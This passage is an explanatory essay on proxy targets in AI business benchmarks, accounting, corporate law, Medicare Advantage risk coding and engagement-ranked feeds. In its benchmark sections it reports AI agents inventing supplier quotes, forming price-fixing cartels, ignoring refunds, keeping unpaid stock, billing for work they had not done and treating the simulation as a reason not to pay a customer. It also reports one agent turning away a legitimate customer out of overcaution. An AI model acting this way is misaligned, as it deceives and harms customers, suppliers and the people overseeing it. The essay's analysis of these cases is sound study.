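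An earlier Anthropic model also recognised misconduct and still engaged in it. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports five games in which Claude Fable 5 was the only model to start price-fixing. In one game it described price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" and later considered proposing it as market stabilisation.

The three models in the September games did not collude. Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times.

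### Whether misconduct raised the balance

A single act of misconduct could raise the balance. With the invented $1.00 quote, Opus 5.5 saved 35 cents on every can it bought at that price. Ignoring a refund request leaves the balance higher by the amount of the refund.

It is much less clear that dishonest models earn more overall. GPT-6 Astra had the highest balance, and Andon reports that it never lied. GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 in refunds and still won, while Opus 5 paid $8.54 in the same games. Sol's predecessor, GPT-5.5, was "basically clean", according to Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*, and won its Arena round by charging less.

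Claude Opus 4.8 provides the strongest evidence of a conflict between honesty and earnings. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that it showed none of the deception seen in earlier models, although it still took part in some price-fixing, and that it earned much less than Opus 4.7. But honesty does not explain two of its mistakes. It sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers, including more than $9,000 in one run for a "membership", and it often left its vending machine nearly empty. Honesty might partly explain a third weakness, which is that Opus 4.8 accepted supplier prices about twice as high as those negotiated by Opus 4.7, which did use deception.

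Similarly, Opus 5.5 stayed out of the cartels that Opus 5 had joined, and its solo balance was nearly $2,000 lower than Opus 5's. Cartels cannot explain that difference, because a solo run has no competitors to collude with.

These comparisons involve a few runs of each model, and the models differ in many ways besides honesty. A stronger test would compare one model under two sets of rules, with and without penalties for deception. The models often recognise that they are in a simulation. Fable 5 gave this as a reason not to pay a customer, so it might treat real people better.

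### How accounts measure a year's trading

The instructions in Vending-Bench 2 tell the agent to maximise its profits and its bank balance, as if these were the same thing, but accountants distinguish them. A bank balance changes when money moves, whereas profit, under the accrual method that most sizeable companies use, changes when a business earns money or becomes liable to pay it. An accountant has to make four kinds of decision to calculate profit this way.

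**Recognition** is the decision about whether and when to record an event in the accounts. Under both international and US rules, a seller generally records revenue when it hands over the goods or services promised in a contract, so sending a bill is not enough. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents each received $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. They invoiced strangers for $12,431, nearly all of it billed by Qwen 3.8 for work it had not done. Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices at once. They produced no revenue under either accrual or cash accounting, because no customer had agreed to buy anything and no money arrived.

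**Accrual** accounting records a debt when it arises. If a supplier delivers $200 of crisps in December and the shop pays in January, the shop's accounts at the end of December include the $200 debt.

**Matching** sets the cost of goods against the sales they produce. Crisps in the storeroom are an asset, and their cost reduces profit only once the shop sells them or throws them away.

**Provisions** cover probable losses of uncertain size or date. The international standard requires a provision when a past event has created an obligation, payment is more likely than not, and the business can make a reliable estimate. A shop that has sold a faulty batch of drinks must therefore allow for refunds without waiting for every customer to complain.

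Suppose an agent starts with $500, sells drinks for $3,000 in cash and pays $1,800 for stock. It also sells $200 of stock that it never pays the supplier for, and it owes customers $150 in refunds. For simplicity, it has no unsold stock at the end and pays no machine fee.

| | Change in cash | Accrual profit |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | +$3,000 | +$3,000 |
| Stock paid for | −$1,800 | −$1,800 |
| Stock sold but never paid for | $0 | −$200 |
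| Refunds owed | $0 | −$150 |
| Result | +$1,200 | +$850 |

The bank balance is now $1,700, and a test like Vending-Bench would report that figure. But the agent owes $350 of it to other people. The remaining $1,350 is the $500 it started with plus $850 in profit.

The cash figure can also be too low. If $300 of the stock the agent had paid for were still in the storeroom, cash would have risen by the same $1,200, while profit would be $1,150. An agent told that its score depends on cash will therefore stop restocking as the last day approaches, which would be a poor plan for a business that stayed open.

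### Misconduct that the accounts would show

Proper bookkeeping would remove the apparent gain from keeping goods without paying. A bookkeeper compares the order, the delivery record and the supplier's invoice, and enters a debt for goods that have arrived without a bill. This would reveal GPT-6 Sol's unpaid stock and Grok 4.7's duplicate shipments, as long as someone other than the agent controlled the delivery records. An auditor could check a sample of those records.

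Refunds are harder to account for. If a customer is owed a refund, honest accounts include the debt whether or not the agent means to pay it. But an agent that keeps its own books can leave the debt out by dismissing every complaint as unfounded, and few customers will sue over the price of a drink.

Lies to suppliers would not appear in the accounts. Suppose the agent in the example had used an invented quote to bring the price of its stock down from $2,100 to $1,800. The accounts would correctly record the $1,800 it paid and show a profit of $850, instead of the $550 it would have made by bargaining honestly.

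Joining a cartel can also raise recorded profit. Opus 4.8 once raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34 per cent after its competitors agreed to do the same, and the higher prices brought in real revenue from the customers who paid them. The accounts would show a loss only if a fine or a claim for damages became probable, which usually requires somebody to discover the agreement first. A better definition of profit cannot solve this, because the harm falls on people whose losses never enter the company's books.

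Accrual profit also has a disadvantage as a target, because it is harder to verify than cash. A bank can confirm a cash balance in minutes, but profit depends on estimates of refunds, unsold stock and unpaid bills. Qwen's invoices did not increase its bank balance, but an agent that kept its own accounts and was rewarded for profit could have recorded them all as sales. Profit is still the better guide to how the business is doing, so a careful owner would look at both figures and ask why they differ.

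Even honest people have to choose what to include in the accounts. In Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, an agent had 24 hours to promote a phone app. The headline reports a loss of $447, but the agent's money fell by only $99.50, from $350 to $250.50.

### Fifteen real businesses in 77 hours

Andon published a new test, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, on December 5, 2026. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon each founded five real businesses, with $1,000 for each. The agents had bank accounts, debit cards, email and web hosting. They had to deliver within 24 hours, offer easy refunds and sell something that a customer could not get by asking a chatbot. They could not approach strangers to find customers.

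All 15 businesses lost money. The individual results in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* add up as follows.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

Andon ranked the models by average profit, so Astra, which sold nothing, came first. It spent only $65 per business on advertising. It also applied the delivery rule so literally that it turned away customers it could have served, including a Santa actor who was available within the 24 hours. Andon attributed Astra's win to "calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy". A model that spent nothing would have broken even and ranked higher.

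The length of the test produces this result. A business pays for advertising and equipment at the start and earns the money back over months. Suppose a new shop spends $300 on advertising in its first week and then makes $50 a week from the customers it finds. After one week it has lost $250 and ranks below a shop that did no business. It breaks even after six weeks and is $2,300 ahead after a year. The test lasted 77 hours, so the final balance reflected all the advertising spending but no sales made after the deadline.

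Accrual accounting would not have changed the order much. It counts the cost of goods as an expense when they are sold, but international and US rules generally require businesses to deduct advertising from profit straight away, because nobody can reliably say which later sales it will bring.

Vending-Bench runs long enough for an agent that does nothing to run out of money. The agent would pay $2 a day until its $500 was gone on day 250, and the test would end soon afterwards.

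A longer test might still not have made Fable's businesses profitable. Adding their losses to their revenue gives costs of about $1,711, or $156 per sale, while the average sale brought in $63. Only 1.7 per cent of clicks on Fable's advertisements led to purchases, compared with about 4 per cent for a typical business run by people. At the human rate, the same spending would have brought in about $1,640. If the extra orders cost nothing to fulfil, Fable's average loss would then have been about $14, and it would have ranked ahead of Astra. Weak advertising, as well as the short test, therefore contributed to its second place. Some of its sales were also seasonal, since one of its two best-selling businesses was called Santa Picked Up.

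The ranking also leaves out the cost of computing, which Andon did not publish. In Bottleneck Labs' 72-hour experiment, the agents used about $2,800 of computing and spent $360 on everything else.

### Jensen's argument for a single objective

The rules of Make Me a Million-Bench set one number to maximise and several limits on how to do it. Economists and management scholars have long disagreed about whether ordinary companies should work this way or pursue several goals at once. Michael Jensen, an economist at Harvard Business School, argued for one objective in *Value Maximization, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function* (2001).

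Jensen first argues, as a matter of logic, that nobody can maximise two quantities at the same time unless they always move together. His example was a manager who has to maximise both profit and market share. To see the difficulty in numbers, suppose a vending machine sells 300 − 100p cans a week at a price of p dollars, and each can costs the business $1.

| Price | Cans sold | Profit |
|---|---|---|
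| $2.50 | 50 | $75 |
| $2.00 | 100 | $100 |
| $1.50 | 150 | $75 |
| $1.00 | 200 | $0 |

Cutting the price from $2.50 to $2.00 raises both sales and profit, but any further cut raises sales and lowers profit. A manager told to maximise both can't use that instruction to choose a price between $2.00 and $1.00, so the manager will choose by some private standard.

This shows only that a company needs some rule for trading one goal against another. The rule could include things other than money, as in a weighted sum of profit plus 50 cents for every can sold. Jensen therefore needed a second argument for his own choice, the company's total long-run market value, including debt as well as shares. When customers pay more for a product than its inputs cost, the company has created something worth more than it used up. On this view, companies that maximise their value also maximise social welfare,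 as long as there are no monopolies and no costs to outsiders.

Jensen's third point was about accountability. Stakeholder theory, which he opposed, asks managers to serve everyone with an interest in the company, including employees, customers, suppliers and neighbours. He objected that the theory does not specify how much weight each group's interests should get. A manager who has failed shareholders can claim to have helped employees, or the reverse, so nobody can show that the manager did a bad job.

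Jensen's objective was long-run value, which is quite different from a bank balance after one year. He warned that pursuing short-term profit can destroy value, and he thought that no company could prosper for long if it mistreated its customers or suppliers. A supplier who discovers an invented quote may refuse to deal with the company again, which would reduce its long-run value. In Vending-Bench, trade lost after day 365 has no effect on the score. Cartels fall under the exception for monopoly, a problem Jensen left to governments.

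### The stakeholder reply

The philosopher R. Edward Freeman made the stakeholder approach well known with *Strategic Management* (1984). In a 2004 reply to defenders of shareholder value, he and two colleagues argued that a manager's main work is finding arrangements from which suppliers, staff, customers and investors all gain, rather than dividing a fixed sum between them. A manager who thinks only about trade-offs may never look for these. This is plausible advice on how to run a company, but it does not tell managers what to do when they cannot find such an arrangement and some group has to lose.

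Herbert Simon, who studied decisions in organisations, had offered another answer in 1964. He argued that a real decision has to satisfy many requirements at once, and that people call one of them "the goal" mainly because it holds their attention. A company can be required to pay every valid refund and never to fix prices, and then make as much profit as it can within those limits. This is consistent with Jensen's logic, since the company still maximises only one quantity. It suits AI agents too, because some limits are easier to check than a weighted sum of everyone's interests. But as the Santa actor shows, an agent that applies a limit too cautiously will refuse business that the limit was never meant to prevent.

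Oliver Hart and the economist Luigi Zingales accept that managers should serve shareholders but deny that this means maximising market value. In a 2017 paper they gave the example of a chain that sells high-capacity gun magazines. Shareholders who dislike the trade could donate their profit to a campaign against gun violence, but ending the sales may cost far less. Since shareholders have ordinary moral concerns, Hart and Zingales propose asking them to vote on such policies. This brings the objective closer to what owners want but gives up the convenience of a single market price.

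### How far company law enforces profit-seeking

Many people believe that the law obliges company directors to maximise profit, and American courts have sometimes come close to saying so. In *Dodge v. Ford Motor Company* (1919), shareholders sued because Henry Ford had stopped paying special dividends and wanted to use the money to expand production and cut the price of cars. The Michigan Supreme Court held that a business exists primarily for the profit of its stockholders, and ordered a dividend of about $19 million. But it refused to stop Ford's new factory, observing that judges are not business experts.

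The second part of the decision describes ordinary practice better. Under the business judgement rule, American courts presume that directors were properly informed, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. A shareholder has to overcome this presumption, for example by showing a conflict of interest or gross negligence. In *Shlensky v. Wrigley* (1968), a shareholder of the Chicago Cubs baseball team complained that the team lost money by refusing to install lights for night games. The team's president thought baseball was a daytime sport and that night games would harm the neighbourhood. The Illinois court dismissed the case without asking which policy would have earned more.

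The reason is partly that a court can establish what profit a company made but not the most it could have made, so it has nothing to compare the directors' result with. The duty becomes stricter where judges do have a comparison, such as competing bids for the company. In *Revlon v. MacAndrews & Forbes* (1986), the Delaware Supreme Court held that once a sale of the company is inevitable, directors must seek the best price for shareholders.

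Directors can also lose in court by announcing some other aim. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), a Delaware court struck down a measure that the founders of the advertising site Craigslist had adopted to protect its community-minded culture from eBay, a minority shareholder. The judge objected to a policy of openly refusing to try to increase the company's value for its stockholders. Directors who say that generosity will help the business in the long run are usually safe.

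British law is more explicit about other interests. The Companies Act 2006 requires directors to act in the way they believe, in good faith, will most likely promote the company's success for the benefit of its members. In doing so, they must have regard to employees, suppliers, customers and the community. The test depends mainly on what the directors honestly believed, so a shareholder can rarely win by showing that another choice would have paid better.

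The law is much firmer about illegal profits. In a 2011 case about the mining company Massey Energy, a Delaware judge wrote that the state "does not charter law breakers". Directors who knowingly let a company break the law lose the protection of the business judgement rule, even if the crime makes money. Delaware also requires directors to be human. If an AI agent formed a price cartel and the directors knowingly let it continue, they could not use the company's bank balance as a defence.

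## Medical billing records as targets in American health care

American doctors and hospitals bill an insurer for nearly everything they do. Each bill, or claim, must state what treatment the patient received and why, so claims give outsiders ready-made data on people's health. Hospitals have used this data to predict which patients need extra help, and the federal government uses diagnoses from such records to set its payments to private insurers.

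### What a claim contains

A claim identifies the patient, the doctor or hospital, and the date and place of treatment. Procedure codes describe what the doctor did, and diagnosis codes give the reason. Both come from national lists. For a man with diabetes and heart failure, a routine office visit might appear as procedure 99213 with diagnoses E11.9 and I50.9. The claim also lists the price charged, and the insurer adds the amount it paid.

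Claims are nearly complete for insured care, because a doctor who sends no claim is usually not paid. An insurer's files also cover every clinic its members visit, while a hospital's own files cover only that hospital. Federal rules make everyone who bills electronically use the same formats and codes, so a researcher can compare a clinic in Ohio with one in Texas. Insurers also check claims before paying them, using software that rejects duplicates, bills for people they do not cover, and treatments that do not fit the diagnosis.

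Insurers check the parts of a claim that affect payment most carefully. A doctor usually earns the same fee for an office visit whether the claim lists one diagnosis or six, so nobody may notice if the other five are wrong or missing. Claims also omit most test results, the severity of many illnesses, care the patient needed but never got, and whether the treatment worked.

### Spending as a proxy for medical need

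Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra nurses and appointments. Places are limited, so software ranks the patients. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* explains that the software often predicts how much each patient will cost and uses that as a proxy for medical need. Sick people generally cost more, and insurers know exactly how much each patient has cost.

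Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) tested one such product in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. They obtained its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients of a large teaching hospital between 2013 and 2015, and compared them with records of the patients' illnesses. The software did not use race. The hospital automatically put patients with scores in the top 3 per cent forward for its programme, and asked doctors to consider others with above-average scores.

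Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the threshold for automatic referral, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. To simulate a fairer selection, the researchers replaced the healthiest white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients from below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. This raised the Black share of automatically referred patients from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

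The software predicted costs equally well for Black and white patients, so the fault lay in the choice of cost as its target. Care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, largely because Black patients had less access to care. A developer who checked the software against its own target would have found nothing wrong. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that cost would also have passed a conventional test of validity, because it is reliable and well recorded.

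### Three labels from the same data

In machine learning, a model's label is the quantity it learns to predict. To isolate the effect of the label, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the same patients and input data. One predicted total cost, another predicted avoidable cost (spending on emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The table describes the 3 per cent of patients whom each model ranked highest.

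| Label | Black share of the top group | Share of all patients' chronic conditions found in the top group | Share of all patients' costs found in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 10.5% | 16.5% |
| Avoidable cost | 21.0% | 13.0% | 14.2% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 14.8% | 12.1% |

Training the model to predict chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the Black share of the top group. It also made the model better at identifying sick patients and worse at identifying expensive ones. A hospital that wants to control its spending might reasonably prefer the model trained on total cost, while one that wants to reach its sickest patients should choose the model trained on chronic conditions. The model trained on avoidable cost falls between the two, probably because people who get little routine care still end up in emergency departments.

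Even with the best label, the share of Black patients was well below the 46.5 per cent in the simulation. The simulation used the patients' actual illnesses, which no model has in advance. The count of chronic conditions also depends on diagnosis, so it misses some illness in people who rarely see a doctor.

*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* shows that when a label is a biased proxy for what people care about, adding an input can make a model better at predicting the label but worse at predicting what people care about. In that case the developer should leave the input out.

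### Changes since the study

The study covered one algorithm at one hospital, as *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out. But the company that made the software found the same pattern in its own data on about 3.7 million patients. The company and the researchers tried a label that combined cost with health. Black patients were still sicker than white patients with the same score, but the gap was 84 per cent smaller.

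New York State regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary sold the software, soon after the study appeared. In 2024 the federal government issued a rule that bars hospitals and insurers with federal funding from discriminating through tools that support decisions about care. The rule also requires them to look for tools that use characteristics such as race, sex or age as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. The software did not use race as an input, so checking for race alone would not have been enough.

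Regular testing has developed more slowly. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* found no agreed numerical method for checking whether a model already in use is biased. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* tested a candidate method on the same three labels and could identify the least biased one from 1,024 patients, 3 per cent of the available data.

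### How a diagnosis becomes a payment

Unlike anyone in the hospital study, insurers in Medicare Advantage have an obvious reason to manipulate the label, because the government pays them more for members with more diagnoses.

Medicare is the federal health insurance programme for people over 65 and some younger people with disabilities. In traditional Medicare, the government pays doctors and hospitals for each service. In Medicare Advantage, it pays a private insurer a fixed sum for each member, and the insurer pays for the care. MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), an annual report to Congress by an independent advisory commission, found that 55 per cent of eligible people were in Medicare Advantage in 2025, and projected payments of $615 billion for 2026.

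If every member brought the same payment, insurers would make money by avoiding sick people. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, therefore adjusts the payment for health. It groups diagnosis codes into conditions and gives each condition a weight, based on what people with that condition cost in traditional Medicare. A member's risk score is the sum of these weights and a weight for age and sex, and the average person in traditional Medicare scores 1. The payment is then

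payment = base rate × risk score × (1 − 0.059).

The last term cuts every score by 5.9 per cent. Congress requires a cut of at least this size because Medicare Advantage insurers record more diagnoses than doctors in traditional Medicare do.

Suppose the base rate is $1,000 a month. A 72-year-old woman has a weight of 0.40 for age and sex and 0.17 for diabetes, so her score is 0.57 and her insurer receives $536 a month. If a doctor also records heart failure, with a weight of 0.36, her score rises to 0.93 and the payment to $875. The extra code is worth $339 a month, or about $4,070 a year. It raises the payment for the following year only, so the insurer needs somebody to record the condition again every year.

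### How insurers find more codes

Doctors record many conditions during ordinary appointments, but insurers also search for ones that doctors have missed. In a chart review, the insurer's staff or contractors read a member's medical records to find diagnoses that don't appear on any bill. Insurers also send nurses to members' homes for health risk assessments, which can produce diagnoses but no treatment. Software can search prescriptions, test results and doctors' notes for signs of uncoded conditions. For example, a prescription for a drug often used in heart failure might trigger a prompt on the doctor's screen.

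The Office of Inspector General of the US health department (HHS OIG) has studied what happens after home visits and linked chart reviews. Its *Medicare Advantage* estimates that questionable use of assessments increased payments by $7.5 billion for 2023. According to RISE's *OIG investigation*, the money came from diagnoses of 1.7 million members who had no other record of a visit, test, procedure or supply for the condition. This averages about $4,400 per person. UnitedHealth Group and Humana, the two largest insurers in the programme, received over $5.4 billion of the total.

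HHS OIG saw two possible explanations, according to the American Hospital Association (AHA, 2024). Either the diagnoses were wrong and the payments improper, or people with serious conditions had not received the care they needed. The records could also be incomplete, since MedPAC finds gaps in the data insurers submit on members' care.

KFF Health News' *Watchdog Calls for Tighter Scrutiny of Medicare Advantage Home Visits* reports that CMS rejected a recommendation to limit payments for diagnoses from home visits that led to no treatment. But in January 2026 CMS proposed to ignore diagnoses from chart reviews that were not linked to an actual appointment. Patil and Graham (2026), in *CMS Takes Aim at Upcoding*, report that this was expected to cut payments for 2027 by 1.53 per cent, or over $7 billion.

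Some added codes are false. The Villages Health, a chain of clinics in Florida, agreed in August 2026 to pay $542 million to settle claims that it had overbilled Medicare. According to the Justice Department, it manufactured diagnosis codes from 2020 to 2024 (Pifer Parduhn, 2026, *Humana-owned Villages Health agrees to $542M settlement for overbilling Medicare*). Humana bought the company in 2025.

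### What the extra coding costs

MedPAC estimates that Medicare will spend $76 billion (14 per cent) more on Medicare Advantage members in 2026 than it would spend on the same people in traditional Medicare. Coding accounts for only $22 billion. Another $57 billion comes from favourable selection, meaning that people who cost less than their risk scores predict are more likely to join. Without these two effects, Medicare Advantage would cost about $3 billion less than traditional Medicare.

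MedPAC estimates that Medicare Advantage risk scores were 14 per cent higher than those of similar people in traditional Medicare in 2024, and projects that this coding gap will fall to 10 per cent in 2026. The main reason is a new risk model that CMS phased in over three years to reduce the effect of differences in coding. After the 5.9 per cent cut, scores in 2026 will still be about 4 per cent too high.

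A uniform cut also treats insurers unequally. In 2024, 16 per cent of members belonged to plans whose extra coding was smaller than the cut, so those plans lost money. Eight companies had scores more than 20 per cent above the level in traditional Medicare. An insurer that codes heavily can use the extra money to offer better benefits and attract members from insurers that do not.

Insurers dispute these estimates. *MedPAC* (Buck, 2026), a memo for the industry-backed Better Medicare Alliance, cites an analysis by CMS leaders that puts the coding difference at only 1.5 to 2 per cent. If correct, that would lower the estimates substantially, but 1.5 per cent of $615 billion is still about $9 billion a year.

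### The insurers' defence of fuller coding

Insurers also argue that their records are more accurate. Doctors in traditional Medicare have little reason to list every condition, so a higher score in Medicare Advantage may reflect illness that goes unrecorded in traditional Medicare. MedPAC accepts that fuller documentation is one cause of the gap, along with fraud and others, and says the available data often cannot separate them. A complete list of conditions can also help an insurer arrange treatment early. MedPAC also says its $76 billion figure is not an estimate of profit. Some of the money pays for benefits such as dental care and lower charges, which members say are their main reason for joining.

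Accurate coding can still produce an overpayment, because CMS calculates the weights from traditional Medicare's less complete records. Suppose doctors in traditional Medicare record only the worse half of heart failure cases, who cost an extra $6,000 each, and miss the milder half, who cost an extra $2,000. The weight for heart failure would then add close to $6,000 to the payment for each recorded patient. An insurer that correctly recorded every case would receive that amount for each patient but spend an average of only $4,000 extra. It would gain about $2,000 per patient, even though an auditor would find every code justified.

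MedPAC estimates that the higher payments will raise premiums by about $175 per person in 2026, including for people in traditional Medicare, who get none of the extra benefits.

### How an audit works

Audits can deal with codes that a patient's medical records don't support. HHS OIG and CMS both run these audits, and CMS calls its programme Risk Adjustment Data Validation.

1. **Sample.** Auditors choose a set of payments and draw some at random. The unit is usually an enrollee-year, meaning one member's diagnoses and payments for one year.
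2. **Match.** The insurer supplies medical records for each case. Trained coders look for a record of a visit in which a suitable clinician documented the condition.
3. **Error rate.** The auditors count the cases without support, recalculate each risk score and compare the correct payment with the actual one. They subtract any underpayments they find.
4. **Extrapolation.** They use the average overpayment in the sample to estimate the total for all the payments from which they drew it.

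In *Medicare Advantage Compliance Audit of Specific Diagnosis Codes That Humana Health Plan Submitted*, HHS OIG sampled 240 enrollee-years from 2017 and 2018. The records did not support the codes in 202 of them, or 84 per cent. Humana had received $642,816 for those codes, of which $497,225 was an overpayment.

HHS OIG chose eight groups of diagnoses that it considered likely to contain errors, so it could extrapolate its results only to other payments for those groups. A random sample of all Humana's codes would almost certainly have given an error rate much lower than 84 per cent.

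### Why auditors claim less than their best estimate

Suppose an insurer has 50,000 enrollee-years under review and the auditors draw 200. In 190 cases, the records support every code. In the other ten, one code has no support, and each of those codes brought in $3,000. The overpayments add up to $30,000, an average of $150 across the 200 cases. The best estimate of the total is

50,000 × $150 = $7.5 million.

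A different random sample might easily have contained six errors or fourteen. Auditors measure this uncertainty from the spread of the overpayments. Here the standard deviation is $655, so the standard error of the average is

$655 / √200 = $46.

A 90 per cent confidence interval extends 1.645 standard errors on either side of the average, from about $74 to $226. For the whole 50,000, the interval is $3.7 million to $11.3 million.

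HHS OIG recommends a refund at the lower limit, in this case $3.7 million. If auditors instead claimed the best estimate, here $7.5 million, roughly half of the insurers they audited would repay more than they owed because of an unlucky sample. The lower limit exceeds what the insurer owes in only about one audit in 20. An insurer has much less reason to complain that the sample was small, because a small sample lowers the bill. In an audit of another insurer, RISE's *OIG audit* reports that HHS OIG used 286 enrollee-years to estimate overpayments of "at least" $4.3 million.

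The lower limit gives auditors a reason to take larger samples. With 800 cases and the same proportion of errors, the best estimate would still be $7.5 million, but the lower limit would rise to about $5.6 million. But each extra case takes staff time, and insurers have to find the records. CMS said in 2025 that it would examine 35 to 200 records per plan, depending on the plan's size.

Extrapolation makes the amounts at stake in an audit large enough for insurers to dispute. Without it, the insurer in the example would return $30,000 and keep the rest of the money. When HHS OIG audited a Humana plan in Louisiana, the company rejected the recommended refund and disputed the findings for 24 of the sampled enrollee-years (HHS OIG, *Medicare Advantage Compliance Audit of Specific Diagnosis Codes That Humana Health Benefit*). In September 2026 HHS OIG published audits of one Humana plan and one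 UnitedHealthcare plan, which put their combined overpayments at almost $180 million for 2020 and 2021 (Pifer Parduhn, 2026, *Federal watchdog accuses Humana, UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage plans of upcoding*).

### The dispute over the audit rules

CMS and the insurers have argued for years about whether audits should allow for coding errors in traditional Medicare. In 2012 CMS planned to reduce the repayments it sought from insurers by an amount called the fee-for-service adjuster, to account for unsupported codes in the data behind its payment weights.

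Suppose a real case of heart failure costs an extra $10,000, but one in ten heart failure codes in traditional Medicare is wrong and belongs to someone with no extra cost. CMS then pays insurers the average extra cost per code, which is $9,000. An insurer with 100 codes and the same error rate receives $900,000, exactly the extra cost of the 90 patients who have heart failure. If an audit takes back $9,000 for each of the ten wrong codes, the insurer is left with $810,000, a shortfall of $90,000 that the adjuster would prevent.

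The argument depends on how many errors traditional Medicare's records contain and how they affect the weights. In 2018, CMS concluded that these errors did not bias payments and proposed to drop the adjuster. It did so in its final rule of February 2023, which also allowed extrapolation for payments from 2018 onwards. But the law firm Mintz (2025) points out that CMS changed its reasons between the proposal and the final rule, where it argued mainly that the law did not require such an adjustment in audits.

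Humana sued, and a federal court in Texas struck down the rule in September 2025. According to midpage's *Humana Inc. v. Becerra* (2025), the judge held that the final rule was not a logical outgrowth of the proposal, so the public had no fair chance to comment on it. The court did not decide whether the adjuster is justified. The actuarial firm Milliman concluded that the ruling returned audits to the 2012 standard.

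The government appealed in November 2025. In its *Defendants' Opening Brief* (2026), it argues that the proposal gave insurers enough notice. A group of economists and health policy scholars filed a brief supporting the government. America's Health Insurance Plans, the insurers' trade association, counters in its *Amicus Brief* (2026) that nobody could comment on a legal argument that CMS had not yet made. Georgetown Litigation Tracker's *Humana Inc. et al. v. Kennedy et al* lists filings up to May 2026 but no decision on the appeal.

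CMS has meanwhile continued its audits, and on November 16, 2026 it proposed changes to them as part of a wider rule against fraud. It expects the changes to recover an average of about $9 billion for each year of payments, according to EconoTimes' *CMS Adds Medicare Advantage Audit Changes to Sweeping Healthcare Proposal* (2026). The public can comment until January 19, 2027. Two days after the announcement, Humana's shares fell 13 per cent and UnitedHealth's fell 10 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *UnitedHealth, Humana, CVS Shares Fall After CMS Audit Proposal* (2026).

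If CMS did recover $9 billion a year, that would equal about 12 per cent of the $76 billion in extra spending that MedPAC estimates for 2026. An audit of codes cannot recover money that Medicare loses through favourable selection or through correct but fuller coding, because neither involves a false diagnosis.

### What an audit of records can establish

Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, explained in *The Audit Society* (1997) why checks of this kind spread far beyond company accounts. Auditors rarely observe the activity they judge, so a hospital or university must first produce records, procedures and measures that an outsider can examine. Power called this making things auditable. He argued that auditors may then check those records and procedures without examining the quality of the work itself.

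A Medicare Advantage auditor in 2026 cannot examine a patient as she was in 2021 and can only read what a clinician wrote. A code for heart failure passes if the note records the condition at a proper visit, even if nobody treated it afterwards. The code can fail if the clinician did not sign the note, even when the patient had heart failure. A payer can reasonably check whether a document supports a payment, but the audit does not show whether the patient got better care.

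Power described two ways organisations respond to audit. In decoupling, they create a separate department to satisfy the auditors and carry on with their work as before. A home visit that produces a well-documented diagnosis but no treatment is much like decoupling. In colonisation, the demands of the audit change the work itself. Coders advise doctors to show in their notes that they monitored, evaluated, assessed or treated each condition, so a doctor may spend part of a short appointment writing sentences for a future auditor, some of which will protect the payment but not help the next doctor.

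An auditor can reduce the problem by comparing a code with a record that someone else made for a different purpose. In May 2026 HHS OIG reported on members who had an acute stroke code on a doctor's claim but no hospital record of one that year. A person with an acute stroke nearly always goes to hospital, so the missing record is strong evidence that the code is wrong. The code proved unsupported in all 97 sampled cases, and the estimated overpayment for 2021 was $462 million (LeadingAge, *HHS OIG Says MA Organizations Overpaid $462M*, 2026). The most likely mistake is coding an old stroke as a new one. The method works less well for conditions such as diabetes or depression, which may leave no second record.

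Medicare pays separately for quality, through a bonus for plans with high star ratings. The bonus will cost about $16 billion in 2026, and 64 per cent of members are in plans that receive it. MedPAC considers the ratings inadequate for judging the care that members can expect. Better measures would need full records of the treatment members receive, but insurers have submitted incomplete records.

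## Time spent and clicks as the target of feeds and chatbots

Social media apps automatically record every click, like and second of viewing. The industry calls this behaviour "engagement", and companies use it to decide what each person sees next. Chatbot developers collect similar data, and in 2025 OpenAI found that training on one kind of it had probably contributed to ChatGPT flattering its users.

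### How a feed ranks posts

When someone opens a social media app, software gathers the posts it could show and predicts how likely that person is to like, share or comment on each one. It then multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

Here p₁ is the probability of the first action and w₁ is the number of points the company gives that action. The score is therefore the number of points a post would earn on average, and the post with the highest score goes to the top.

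In 2018 Facebook rebuilt its feed around a measure it called "meaningful social interactions". The Wall Street Journal (2021) obtained internal documents that gave the weights: 1 point for a like, 5 for an emoji reaction or a share without added text, and 30 for a significant comment. Facebook also adjusted the points for how closely two people were connected, but the example below ignores this. Suppose the software has to choose between a friend's holiday photo and a neighbour's angry post about parking charges.

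| Action | Weight | Holiday photo: probability | Points | Parking post: probability | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 20% | 0.20 | 5% | 0.05 |
| Emoji reaction | 5 | 4% | 0.20 | 8% | 0.40 |
| Share without text | 5 | 1% | 0.05 | 4% | 0.20 |
| Significant comment | 30 | 1% | 0.30 | 4% | 1.20 |
| Score | | | 0.75 | | 1.85 |

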